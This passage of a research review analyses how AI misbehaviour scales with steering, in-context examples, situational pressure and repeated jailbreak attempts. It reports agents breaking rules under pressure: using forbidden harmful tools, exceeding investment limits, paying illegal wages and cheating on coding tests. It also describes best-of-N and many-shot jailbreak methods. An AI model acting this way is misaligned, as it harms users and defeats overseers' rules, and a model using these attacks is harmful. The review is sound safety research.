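The effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds but not in percentages. In the table, steering that adds 2 units to the log-odds raises the rate by under two percentage points on its own, and 16 examples raise it by about 12. Together they raise it by almost 50, even though each changes the log-odds by the same amount as it does alone. The larger combined rise in percentage points therefore does not mean that steering made the model more sensitive to examples.

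If a researcher plots the rate on a grid of steering strength against number of examples, the crossover points form a line. Bigelow and colleagues call this line a phase boundary, a physics term for a line such as the one between ice and water. In their equation, the probability changes continuously across the line.

The equation also makes the dispute about safety training more precise. Training could lower b, which would move the curve to the right. If b fell from −6 to −9 in the invented case, the crossover point would move from 36 examples to 81. Training could instead lower γ, the weight of each example. With b still at −6, halving γ would move the crossover point to 144 examples, and a γ of zero would remove it. Ackerman and Panickssery's flatter curves look like a fall in γ. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the pretrained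 and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found something closer to a fall in b. Tuning made unsafe behaviour less likely at the start, but enough examples still brought it back.

### How well the equation fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. They used the same kind of yes-or-no question as in their steering tests, with 1,000 statements for each persona. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the rest, so a model could not match the persona just by agreeing with everything. Each prompt contained 0 to 128 examples. For each number of examples and each steering strength, the researchers averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. This gave 725 averages for each model and persona, to which they fitted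 only four numbers: a, b, γ and α.

On held-out data, the correlation between the predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation between the predicted and measured crossover points was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen. The researchers also tested the much larger Llama-3.1-70B and again found a correlation of 0.98.

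These numbers are impressive for such a simple equation, but the test was easier than it sounds. In each round, the researchers held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths and fitted the equation to all the others, so every fit included results for all 25 example counts, from 0 to 128. The test shows that the equation can fill in results for a missing steering strength. It did not cover predicting a model's behaviour with 100 examples from measurements with 10, which someone testing a model before release would more often want to do.

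The equation also fails under very strong steering, where the probability of the persona's answer moves towards 50% even with many examples in the prompt. A broken model scores 50% on a balanced yes-or-no test, so for a rare behaviour the breakdown would look like a large rise in misbehaviour. In the blackmail experiment, by contrast, a broken model scored zero because gibberish never counts as blackmail. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that their method may have built a poor vector for it, or that the model may not represent these personas in a way a vector can capture.

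### Different equations, nearly the same curve

A high correlation does not show that this equation is the right one, because different equations can fit almost equally well. Arora and colleagues fitted four formulas to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The average errors were all between 16.0% and 16.8% of the average probability, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In their Bayesian formula, the log-odds of the two hypotheses rise in proportion to N, while in the simplest form of their logistic formula, the log-odds of the behaviour rise with the logarithm of N. Bigelow and colleagues' equation lies between the two.

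The table compares simple versions of all three, with the constants set so that they agree at 16 and 64 examples. The middle column is the invented case from above.

| Examples | Log-odds rise with N | Log-odds rise with √N | Log-odds rise with log N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 64 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 128 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% |

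All three curves would look much the same on a graph, but with one example in the prompt, the middle and right-hand columns differ by a factor of about 150. Across the 25 example counts that Bigelow and colleagues used, those two columns have a correlation above 0.99. A correlation of 0.98 with the data is therefore very weak evidence about rare behaviour when the prompt contains few examples.

Other evidence is mixed. The power law of Anil and colleagues implies that when a probability is close to 100%, the remaining gap shrinks as a power of N. The right-hand formula has this property, whereas in the √N formula the gap shrinks much faster. But Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial data, fitted each formula to the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula did best, with an error of 4.9% of the average probability, compared with 8.1% for the logistic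 formula. Bigelow and colleagues read their probabilities directly from the model, so they could probably determine which formula fits their own models by plotting the log-odds for the first ten examples.

### Open-ended answers

*In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the equation on models that wrote their own answers instead of choosing yes or no. The examples were harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, phrased as if the model were talking about itself. As the number of facts grew, the share of answers in which Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler followed a sigmoid, passing 50% at around 6 facts and nearing 100% by 15. Its average alignment score on unrelated questions also fell, from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five main questions and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

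Other results fit the equation less well. GPT-4.1 levelled off at around 90%, whereas the equation always approaches 100%. With examples based on the killer robot from *The Terminator*, GPT-4.1 reached 44% after a single example and levelled off between 70% and 79%. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change in persona, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples change the persona only if they point to a coherent character that the model already knows from its training data. That would explain the flat curves, but it would also mean nobody can predict the effect of N examples without knowing which character the model will infer.

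The first few examples can even have the opposite effect to later ones. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to take on the Hitler persona and then gave it examples of ordinary AI answers. In the versions with the least fine-tuning, the first four to eight examples made the persona more likely, and only later ones made it less likely. The researchers think the initial rise occurred because the question-and-answer format resembled the fine-tuning data. The equation can't account for this reversal, because in it every example shifts the probability in the same direction.

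It's also unclear whether these models "believe" anything. One reader who tried a similar experiment found Llama 3.3 70B remarking that the answers seemed to describe a particular person from the early twentieth century. Berczi and colleagues replied that personas created by examples are largely role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the examples are evidence for one specific character. In that study, facts about the right historical figure produced an effect of 0.88, and facts about other figures still produced 0.67. The authors conclude that biographical facts in general lead the model to favour views people held in the past, and that the specific person adds only a little. The equation could fit equally well in either case, because it describes only how likely the model is to give certain answers.

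The number of examples may not always be the right variable to measure. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that harmful answers did not become steadily more common as examples accumulated, and that the length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples. Adding examples also makes the prompt longer, so an experiment that varies only the number of examples cannot separate the two effects.

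Steering and examples are not fully interchangeable, even in the models where their effects add up. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the same three small models write freely and scored the results from 0 to 4. When the target was a broad personality trait, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.5 with a difference-of-means vector and 2.9 with a prompt containing three examples. When the target was specific wording that expressed the trait, it scored 0.07 with the vector and 3.2 with the prompt. Xu and colleagues had already searched for the best steering strength, so a stronger vector would not have closed the gap. The equation may therefore apply only to broad traits.

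### Is the change sudden?

The curves that Bigelow and colleagues describe as sudden look that way partly because of the horizontal axis. In the invented case without steering, the rate takes about 53 examples to rise from 10% to 90%, from roughly the 14th to the 67th, and no single example adds more than 2.2 percentage points. On an ordinary axis, that is a fairly gentle slope. Researchers often use a logarithmic axis, which spaces 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 examples equally. The rate then rises from 0.7% to 12% over the first four steps and to 88% over the next two. This looks like a jump because every step has the same width, even though the first four add only 15 examples in total and the last two add 48.

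In larger models, the change can be sudden however the number of examples is plotted. Llama-3.1-70B began to match Bigelow and colleagues' personas after a few examples, and Llama 3.3 70B took on the Hitler persona almost completely within 15 short facts, which a user could add in a minute. A curve this steep is hard to tell from a true jump, because examples can only be added one at a time.

Steering can avoid this problem because its strength can take any value. A researcher can keep the number of examples just below the crossover point and increase the steering in small steps to move the model across the same boundary more slowly. Bigelow and colleagues effectively did this by changing the strength in steps of 0.1 between −1 and 1 at every number of examples. Llama-3.1-8B's response to steering remained sigmoid across different numbers of examples, with no sign of a jump at the boundary.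 This is good evidence against a threshold in the average response, although responses to individual prompts could still change more abruptly.

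## Does situational pressure raise misbehaviour by degrees or all at once?

Situational pressure is anything in a model's circumstances that makes breaking a rule useful even though nobody has asked the model to break it, such as a deadline, a shortage of money, a threat to replace the model, or a target it cannot meet honestly. This differs from a steering vector or a prompt full of bad examples, which pushes a model towards a particular kind of behaviour. AI agents, which can use software tools as well as write text, are likely to face such pressure in ordinary work.

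Misbehaviour can jump under situational pressure, but the clearest jump so far came when a change to the task made it impossible for the model to meet its target within the rules. In the experiment with the most levels of pressure, misbehaviour appeared even at the lowest levels. Neither result is good evidence that the models themselves have a threshold.

Pressure is harder to measure than steering strength or the number of examples. Researchers can usually say that one message is more threatening than another, but not by how much. A steep section in a graph of misbehaviour against pressure is therefore weak evidence of a threshold, because spacing the pressure levels further apart would make it gentler. A flat section followed by a rise is better evidence, since changing the spacing can't create or remove it.

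### Twelve levels of pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) combines 979 workplace scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks. The pressures are time, money, scarce resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power, and signs that nobody is checking. In each scenario the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions present both as able to finish the job, but forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The tools are simulated, and the safe one always returns an error that the agent cannot fix. The agent can then keep trying, give up, or use the harmful tool.

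At level 0 the agent receives only the task. It then receives up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last, whose senders range from automated systems to senior executives. The deadline scale, for example, runs from more than six months away to less than an hour away. The agent has up to twelve turns at each level and remembers everything that has happened. The run ends as soon as the agent uses the harmful tool.

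Over whole runs, the rate of misuse went from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an average of 46.9% across twelve models. At level 0 the average was 18.6%. Multiplying each model's overall rate by the share of its misuse that had happened by each level gives these approximate curves:

| Runs with misuse by level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2% | 6% | 7% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
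| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4% | 11% | 12% | 14% | 19% | 23% |
| o3-mini | 14% | 18% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 14% | 16% | 22% | 36% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 52% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 50% | 56% | 61% | 65% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35% | 49% | 53% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
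| Qwen 3 8B | 57% | 63% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4% | 31% | 51% | 71% | 77% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% | 58% | 69% | 77% | 78% | 79% |

Most of these curves climb fastest at the start and then level off, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost reached its maximum by level 4. The main exception is GPT-4o, which jumps at level 1 and then rises at a fairly steady rate that Sehwag and colleagues describe as closer to linear. None of the curves is flat at first and then rises.

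### More pressure or more chances?

These curves would rise even if all twelve messages were equally mild, because each message gives the agent another chance to misbehave. If the chance were 4% at every level, about 41% of runs would include misuse by the end. A better measure of the effect of pressure is how often agents misuse the tool at a given level if they have not done so before:

| Level | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
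|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 37% |
| 1 | 11% | 3.8% | 28% | 34% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 29% | 26% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 19% | 10% |
| 8 | 3.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.4% |
| 12 | 3.9% | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |

From level 2 onwards, GPT-4o's chance of misuse stays between 2% and 6%, so its steady climb looks much like the result of repeated opportunities. For the other three models, the chance falls steeply as the pressure rises. For each of the twelve models, the chance is highest at level 0, 1 or 2.

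The scenarios in which a model gives in easily drop out early, leaving those in which it might never give in. This selection could hide a real effect of the later messages, so the results don't show that severe pressure is safer than mild pressure. Researchers could check by starting fresh runs at each pressure level, or by sending twelve equally mild messages and comparing the results, but PropensityBench's protocol does neither.

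Gemini 2.0 Flash comes closest to a jump, with its misuse rate rising from 4% to 28% after the first pressure message. But that message, sent after the agent's safe tool has repeatedly failed, also shows that somebody still wants the job done. A neutral reminder might have had the same effect. More than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which could be due to either the pressure or the reminder.

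The name of the harmful tool sometimes mattered more than the pressure. Sehwag and colleagues replaced names such as "force privilege escalation for log access" with harmless-sounding ones such as "enable direct log access mode", without changing the tools' functions or the warnings. This raised the share of runs in which o4-mini used the harmful tool after all twelve messages from 15.8% to 59.3%. Even at level 0, o4-mini used the renamed tool in about 33% of runs, twice the rate that all twelve messages produced with the original name. The new names barely affected Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose rate went from 77.8% to 78.6%. A pressure level that is tolerable with one set of tool names may therefore be dangerous with another.

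### A jump in a trading task

The sharpest jump comes from EconSafeBench, a set of simulated economic tasks that Ling, Han and Wang (2026) describe in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*. In one task, the agent manages investments and must not put too much money into a single risky asset. In another, it sets wages and must not go below the legal minimum.

Pressure to perform can lead models to break rules more often than a direct request does. In one-off versions of the investment task, all eight models refused every explicit request to exceed the limit. With only a target for returns, GPT-5.4-mini exceeded it 92% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 94%. Wage decisions showed the opposite pattern. Models set illegal wages in 44% to 100% of decisions when the user asked for one, but in 0% to 25% when they had only a cost target.

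Ling and colleagues also ran each model for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods. They made the target harder every ten periods, so each run had three phases. In matched control runs the target stayed at its starting level. No model broke either rule in a control run, so the length of the run can't explain the violations. With rising targets, there were still no violations in the first phase of either task or in the second phase of the wage task. The other phases looked very different:

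| Share of decisions breaking the rule | Investments, phase 2 | Investments, phase 3 | Wages, phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93.3% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 76.7% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 66.7% |

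In the investment task, seven of the eight models went from full compliance to breaking the rule in 90–100% of decisions within one phase. Gemini-2.5-Flash's violation rate rose in two steps. Ling and colleagues call the change abrupt, but they attribute its step-like shape to how they raised the target. Once the new target exceeded what any legal trade could achieve, the agent could not meet it legally in any of the phase's ten periods.

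In the final phase of the wage task, for example, the target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum of 2,320. An agent can meet a target above the minimum legally and gains nothing by breaking the law, but it can meet a target below the minimum only by setting an illegal wage. The task therefore has a threshold at 2,320 yuan, regardless of the model.

The results support this explanation. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the investment rule in nearly every decision but never paid an illegal wage, so neither model has a single level of pressure at which it abandons rules. In the investment task, the average violation rate also fell slightly between phases 2 and 3, from 87.5% to 84.0%. The target was already impossible in phase 2, so making it harder seems to have had little effect.

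Of the five models that paid illegal wages, only Qwen3-Max did so in every period of the final phase, which was past the task's threshold. The published spread between runs is small enough to imply that every run by the other four included both legal and illegal wages in its last ten periods. These models may have alternated between the two, or they may have paid legal wages for a few periods and illegal wages from then on. Results for each period would show which. There were only three runs per model, and decisions within a run are not independent because the agent's memory includes earlier ones.

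### Separating the task from the model

EconSafeBench can't show whether the models also have thresholds, because it didn't test the targets where one would appear. In the wage task, for example, two hypothetical models could both have log-odds of −6 of setting an illegal wage while the target is legal. The gradual model's log-odds rise by 1 for every 20 yuan that the target falls below the minimum. The abrupt model's probability of setting an illegal wage jumps to 50% as soon as the target becomes illegal.

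| Target in yuan | Below the minimum by | Gradual model | Abrupt model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2,320 | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2,300 | 20 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 2,260 | 60 | 5% | 50% |
| 2,220 | 100 | 27% | 50% |
| 2,200 | 120 | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who tests only legal targets and 2,200 yuan will get the same results from both models. The obvious fix is to test many targets above and below the minimum, with a fresh run for each so that earlier decisions cannot influence later ones.

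Smaller steps alone are not enough, because the abrupt model might be reacting to its task becoming impossible. Researchers should also keep the target fixed and move the legal minimum. If the jump moves with the minimum, the task determines where it occurs. They could then keep the target just beyond what the model can legally achieve and gradually raise the reward for meeting it. The task would be equally impossible at every reward, so a flat stretch followed by a jump in misbehaviour would be evidence of a threshold in the model. A steady rise in the log-odds of misbehaviour would point to a sigmoid. Another control, in which the target rises just as fast but remains achievable, would show whether models react to demanding targets or only to impossible ones.

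*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes a similar experiment, in which the rule stays fixed while the value of completing the task rises. Under its theory, a model that responds linearly to the stakes becomes steadily more likely to break the rule, while a model that lumps similar situations together is equally likely to break it in all of them. The paper argues that existing studies do not isolate these mechanisms.

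Economic games already offer a method. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) varied the reward for a gamble and estimated the reward at which the model would take it half the time. It did the same for offers to split 100 tokens, and called the 50% point the "acceptance threshold", which this report calls a crossover point.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures the effect of pressure more finely, though for a much simpler kind of pressure. The researchers told a model not to use a word and measured how likely it was to use that word without the instruction. Over 40,000 samples, the fitted violation rate rose from about 5% for words the model would almost never have used to 45% for words it was almost certain to use. The raw rate also rose almost continuously, although individual prompts varied widely around the average.

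### Pressure that builds up during a run

Pressure can also build up without a message or a new target, as an agent works and runs out of permitted options. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) calls this "agentic pressure". In its example, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight. It searches for trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, tries some alternatives and finally books a flight as an "exception". When the researchers removed the urgency from the request, the agent met the same dead end but refused.

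Two agents can receive the same instructions and be under different amounts of pressure, depending on what they have already tried. A test that lets the model make only one decision would miss this difference. The record of failed attempts also stays in the prompt, so the agent may partly be reacting to its own earlier text.

Jiang and Tang compared only low and high pressure. From low to high pressure, the share of constraints satisfied fell from 71% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers hid the urgency and the failed attempts from the part of the system that plans, Gemini's drop shrank from 22 points to 12.5. These results suggest that pressure matters, but with two levels of pressure, the relationship could be a straight line, a sigmoid or a threshold.

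*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026), a follow-up paper, predicts that rule-following collapses suddenly. In its model, pressure P grows with the ratio of remaining work to remaining resources, and urgent requests multiply it. If refusing means certain failure and breaking the rule means certain success, the agent's penalty is P for refusing and a fixed λ for breaking the rule. The agent chooses the smaller penalty, so it switches from refusal to violation as soon as P exceeds λ.

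The sudden switch follows from assuming that the agent always picks the cheaper option, which has the same effect as greedy decoding. Suppose instead that the agent chooses at random but favours the cheaper option, so that

log-odds of breaking the rule = β·(P − λ)

where β is how strongly the agent responds to the difference in cost. The probability is then a sigmoid with its crossover point at P = λ. The same account of pressure can therefore produce a threshold or a gradual rise, and the experiments in the follow-up are the same comparison of low and high pressure. Jiang and colleagues themselves describe their equations as conceptual abstractions that are not meant for calculation.

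Their ratio of work to resources suggests one reason why agents might appear to start misbehaving suddenly. If the remaining work would take five steps, the ratio is 0.25 with 20 steps left, 0.5 with ten, 1 with five and 5 with one. Most of the increase comes in the last few steps. An agent whose misbehaviour rose smoothly with this ratio would show little of it for most of the run, then seem to change abruptly just before the deadline.

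Misbehaviour can fall as a run gets longer. In the multi-round scenarios of *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), agents began to commit fewer violations after round 6. They turned to avoidance and stalling, and ordinary assistance made up 50–65% of their actions between rounds 10 and 15.

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested how many messages from a manager it takes before an agent gives in. The agent, a DeepSeek model, had to email only those clients of a simulated investment firm who had consented to marketing, while the manager kept demanding a bigger audience. It contacted people it should not have in two of 15 runs with three messages. With six messages it did so in four of 15, though the abstract reports two. With so few runs, the difference between three and six messages could easily be chance. When the instructions left out who was eligible, six messages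 produced violations in 13 of 15 runs.

The shape of the response to pressure also depends on what counts as misbehaviour. With six messages and clear instructions, the agent searched for ineligible people in all 15 runs but rarely emailed them. The misbehaviour rate is therefore 100% if searches count and at most 27% if only emails do. Searching may be harmless in itself, but it puts the agent one decision away from a violation.

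### Tests on newer models

Ozer and Nti (2026) tested more recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They first asked seven models to choose between an honest option and a shortcut at five levels of pressure: none, a deadline, an impossible task, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. Each step raised the odds of choosing the shortcut by 40%, but this figure assumes that every step has the same effect, so it can't show whether the odds jumped at a particular step. Nearly all the shortcuts came from role-play. Models chose the shortcut in 64 of 700 dilemmas when told to imagine human impulses, and in one of 700 when answering as themselves.

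They then gave five of the models coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification, so an honest solution could not pass every test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of attempts, although it had never chosen a shortcut in the dilemmas. The two Claude models never cheated. The effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. A 40% increase in the odds of cheating would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's rate only from 86% to about 90%, which is too small a change to detect with 40 attempts at each of three pressure levels. When the instructions included one more sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests, no model cheated in any of the 280 attempts. Much of the cheating may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

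A change in the kind of pressure can be mistaken for a large increase in its amount. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, told purchasing agents that the law required environmentally certified suppliers, which cost at least $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt didn't mention a penalty, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that violators faced an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, its compliance fell to 34%. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48%, while GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash stayed at 100%.

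Some models broke the rule more often when it first carried a fine, although a fine should discourage violations. Okamoto and colleagues suggest that naming a fine turns a prohibition into a price. There may be no meaningful intermediate step between a rule with no stated price and a rule with one, in which case testing smaller increments could not smooth out the jump.

Some pressures even make models more cautious. *GAIN* (2026) compared people with language models in workplace dilemmas and found that a personal incentive raised people's rate of rule-breaking from 10.9% to 20.1% but lowered it in the models. Under pressure, GPT-5 also referred the decision to a human in 54–72% of cases, up from 31.3%. A single scale from low to high pressure would hide these differences, because the same change may increase the pressure on one model and reduce it on another.

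## How does the success of attacks grow with the number of attempts?

Each pressure message in PropensityBench also gave the agent another chance to misbehave. Attackers can use repetition on its own, sending a model a harmful request, or random variations of it, until the model complies. Repetition differs from steering, examples and pressure, which change the model's state and so the probability that any one answer is harmful. If every attempt starts a new conversation, the model is in the same state on the thousandth attempt as on the first, and the attacker has only collected more answers.

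Repeated attacks of this kind have no threshold number of attempts at which they start to work. The first attempt already has some chance of working, and each later one raises the overall chance of success by slightly less than the one before. Researchers still disagree about how quickly that chance approaches 100%, which depends on how many requests the model almost never answers.

### One request

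Let p be the elicitation probability of a request, so that a single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and

probability of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail falls exponentially with N, and is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. With p at 1%, the attacker's probability of success is 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. This probability rises fastest at the first attempt, although plotting the number of attempts on a logarithmic axis would hide this.

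When the chance p that a single attempt succeeds is small, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts depends almost entirely on the product pN, so tripling p helps the attacker as much as tripling the number of attempts. Adding one unit to the log-odds of success nearly triples a small p, which cuts the number of attempts needed by about 63%.

Repeating an attack only helps if something varies between attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a safety-trained model to do what it would normally refuse. Repeating an unchanged request 500 times hardly helped at a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always gives the same answer. At a temperature of 1, trying 500 random variations of each request obtained a harmful answer from GPT-4o for 56% of requests, 22 times the rate for unchanged requests.

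A random variation changes the model's state a little, but the formula still holds if the attacker draws a new variation for every attempt, with p as the average elicitation probability over all the variations. A variation that works once does not work reliably when reused. When Hughes and colleagues tried this, they got another harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

### Many requests of unequal difficulty

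Attack success rates are measured over a set of requests, and some are much harder than others. Suppose p is 1% for half of the requests and 0.01% for the other half. The last column shows what would happen if every request instead had the average p, about 0.5%.

| Attempts | Easier half | Harder half | Attack success rate | If every p were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
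| 10 | 10% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 32% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10% | 55% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 82% | 100% |

The average success rate doesn't follow a single exponential, although the rate for each half of the requests does. It rises quickly while attacks are succeeding on the easier requests, then slows down because only the harder ones remain. Someone who knew only the average p would expect nearly complete success after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 55%.

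When requests have many levels of difficulty, these stages can merge into a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x. After N attempts, the requests that survive are mostly those with p below about 1/N, so the share that survives is roughly proportional to N^(−b). When b is 0.3, for example, it takes ten times as many attempts to halve the number of surviving requests.

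If p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average survival is exactly 1/(N + 1), a power law with b close to 1, even though survival for each request falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law at large N requires this particular concentration of requests near p = 0.

They checked the explanation against Hughes and colleagues' data and found exponential curves for individual requests. The explanation also accounted for the exception of Llama 3 8B, where attacks had succeeded faster than any power law would predict. Every request to that model had succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

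The exponent therefore depends partly on the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear so often because people design benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty, and because a neat law attracts more interest than a messy curve.

### Forecasting from fewer attempts

Hughes and colleagues reported the original power law in December 2024. They made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests and succeeded on 89% of them with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking Claude once, without variations, had worked for 0.6%. They fitted

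−log(attack success rate) = a·N^(−b)

which is nearly the same as a power law for survival once most requests have fallen. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate for text requests at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

There were already signs that the power law was not exact. Its forecasts were consistently too low for the models that ended up most vulnerable, and GPT-4o's curve was not straight on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* why fitting a straight line is risky. Every point on the curve reuses the same attempts, so the errors are not independent. A power law may also hold only at large N, in which case a line through the early points can have the wrong slope.

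Kazdan and colleagues instead estimated how p varies between requests and calculated the curve from that. They assumed a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters called α and β. In January 2026, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used the same assumption to derive a simple forecasting rule:

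survival after N attempts ≈ (survival after n attempts) × (n/N)^α

Suppose attacks have failed on 40% of requests after 100 attempts, and the fitted exponent α is 0.4. The rule predicts that they will still have failed on 40% × (100/1,000)^0.4, or 16%, after 1,000 attempts, for an attack success rate of 84%.

Feng and colleagues tested the rule on twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted success at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true p, was off by 12.04 points. Under that method, a request with no successes in 100 attempts is predicted never to succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that the usual standard error is also zero when there are no successes, which makes the mistaken estimate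 look certain.

These forecasts are good but extend only tenfold beyond the data. Feng and colleagues also warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and judge, and may change if any of these three changes. These parameters would be a poor guide to the riskiest queries from ordinary users.

### An exponent that keeps rising

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that there is no fixed exponent. It uses a model from physics in which a particle must get over a barrier to escape. Here the language model must get over a barrier of height E to give a harmful answer, which it does with probability p = e^(−E). E depends partly on the request and partly on the random variation. Five numbers describe how both parts vary, but if the attacker draws one answer per variation, the success curve depends almost entirely on the mean and spread of E across requests.

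For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the mean barrier is 4.40 and the standard deviation is 1.76. Therefore p is 1.2% for a typical request, 0.2% for a request one standard deviation harder, and 0.04% for a request two standard deviations harder. The same model before instruction tuning has a mean barrier of 0.72, which makes p about 49%.

Biroli assumes that E roughly follows a bell curve. Requests with extremely small p are then rarer than under any power law, so the survival curve keeps getting steeper on logarithmic axes. To test this, Biroli made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two Qwen models. On the 7B model, the local exponent, which measures how steeply survival falls at a given N, rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Making ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the number of surviving requests at the first exponent and cut it almost eightfold at the second. With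 a stricter judge, the exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.65.

The Beta distribution's exponent also rises at first before settling at α, so a rising exponent does not rule it out. How well each formula predicts later attempts is better evidence. Biroli fitted all three formulas to results from up to 100 variations and compared their predictions with the measured survival for up to 10,000. The table gives the typical factor by which each formula's predictions were off, where 1 is a perfect match.

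| Model and judge | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, lenient judge | 1.2 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Qwen 3B, strict judge | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 7B, lenient judge | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 7B, strict judge | 1.07 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B, both must agree | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The barrier model does best in every row. It also did better than the Beta distribution when Biroli fitted both to half of the requests and predicted the other half. But forecasting with it still takes a lot of data. Biroli fitted it to 300 answers for each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 answers per request, which is three times the number of attempts it then predicted. Feng and colleagues used 100.

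The evidence is also limited because only two of the paper's five models, both Qwen, had the 10,000-attempt runs and the second judge. Biroli tested the other three on 100 requests each, with 40 variations per request. Most of the variations were made by adding random noise inside the model, which an outside attacker could not do. Random changes to the text gave a curve of the same kind on the 3B model, but with different parameters.

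### Does the curve turn exponential?

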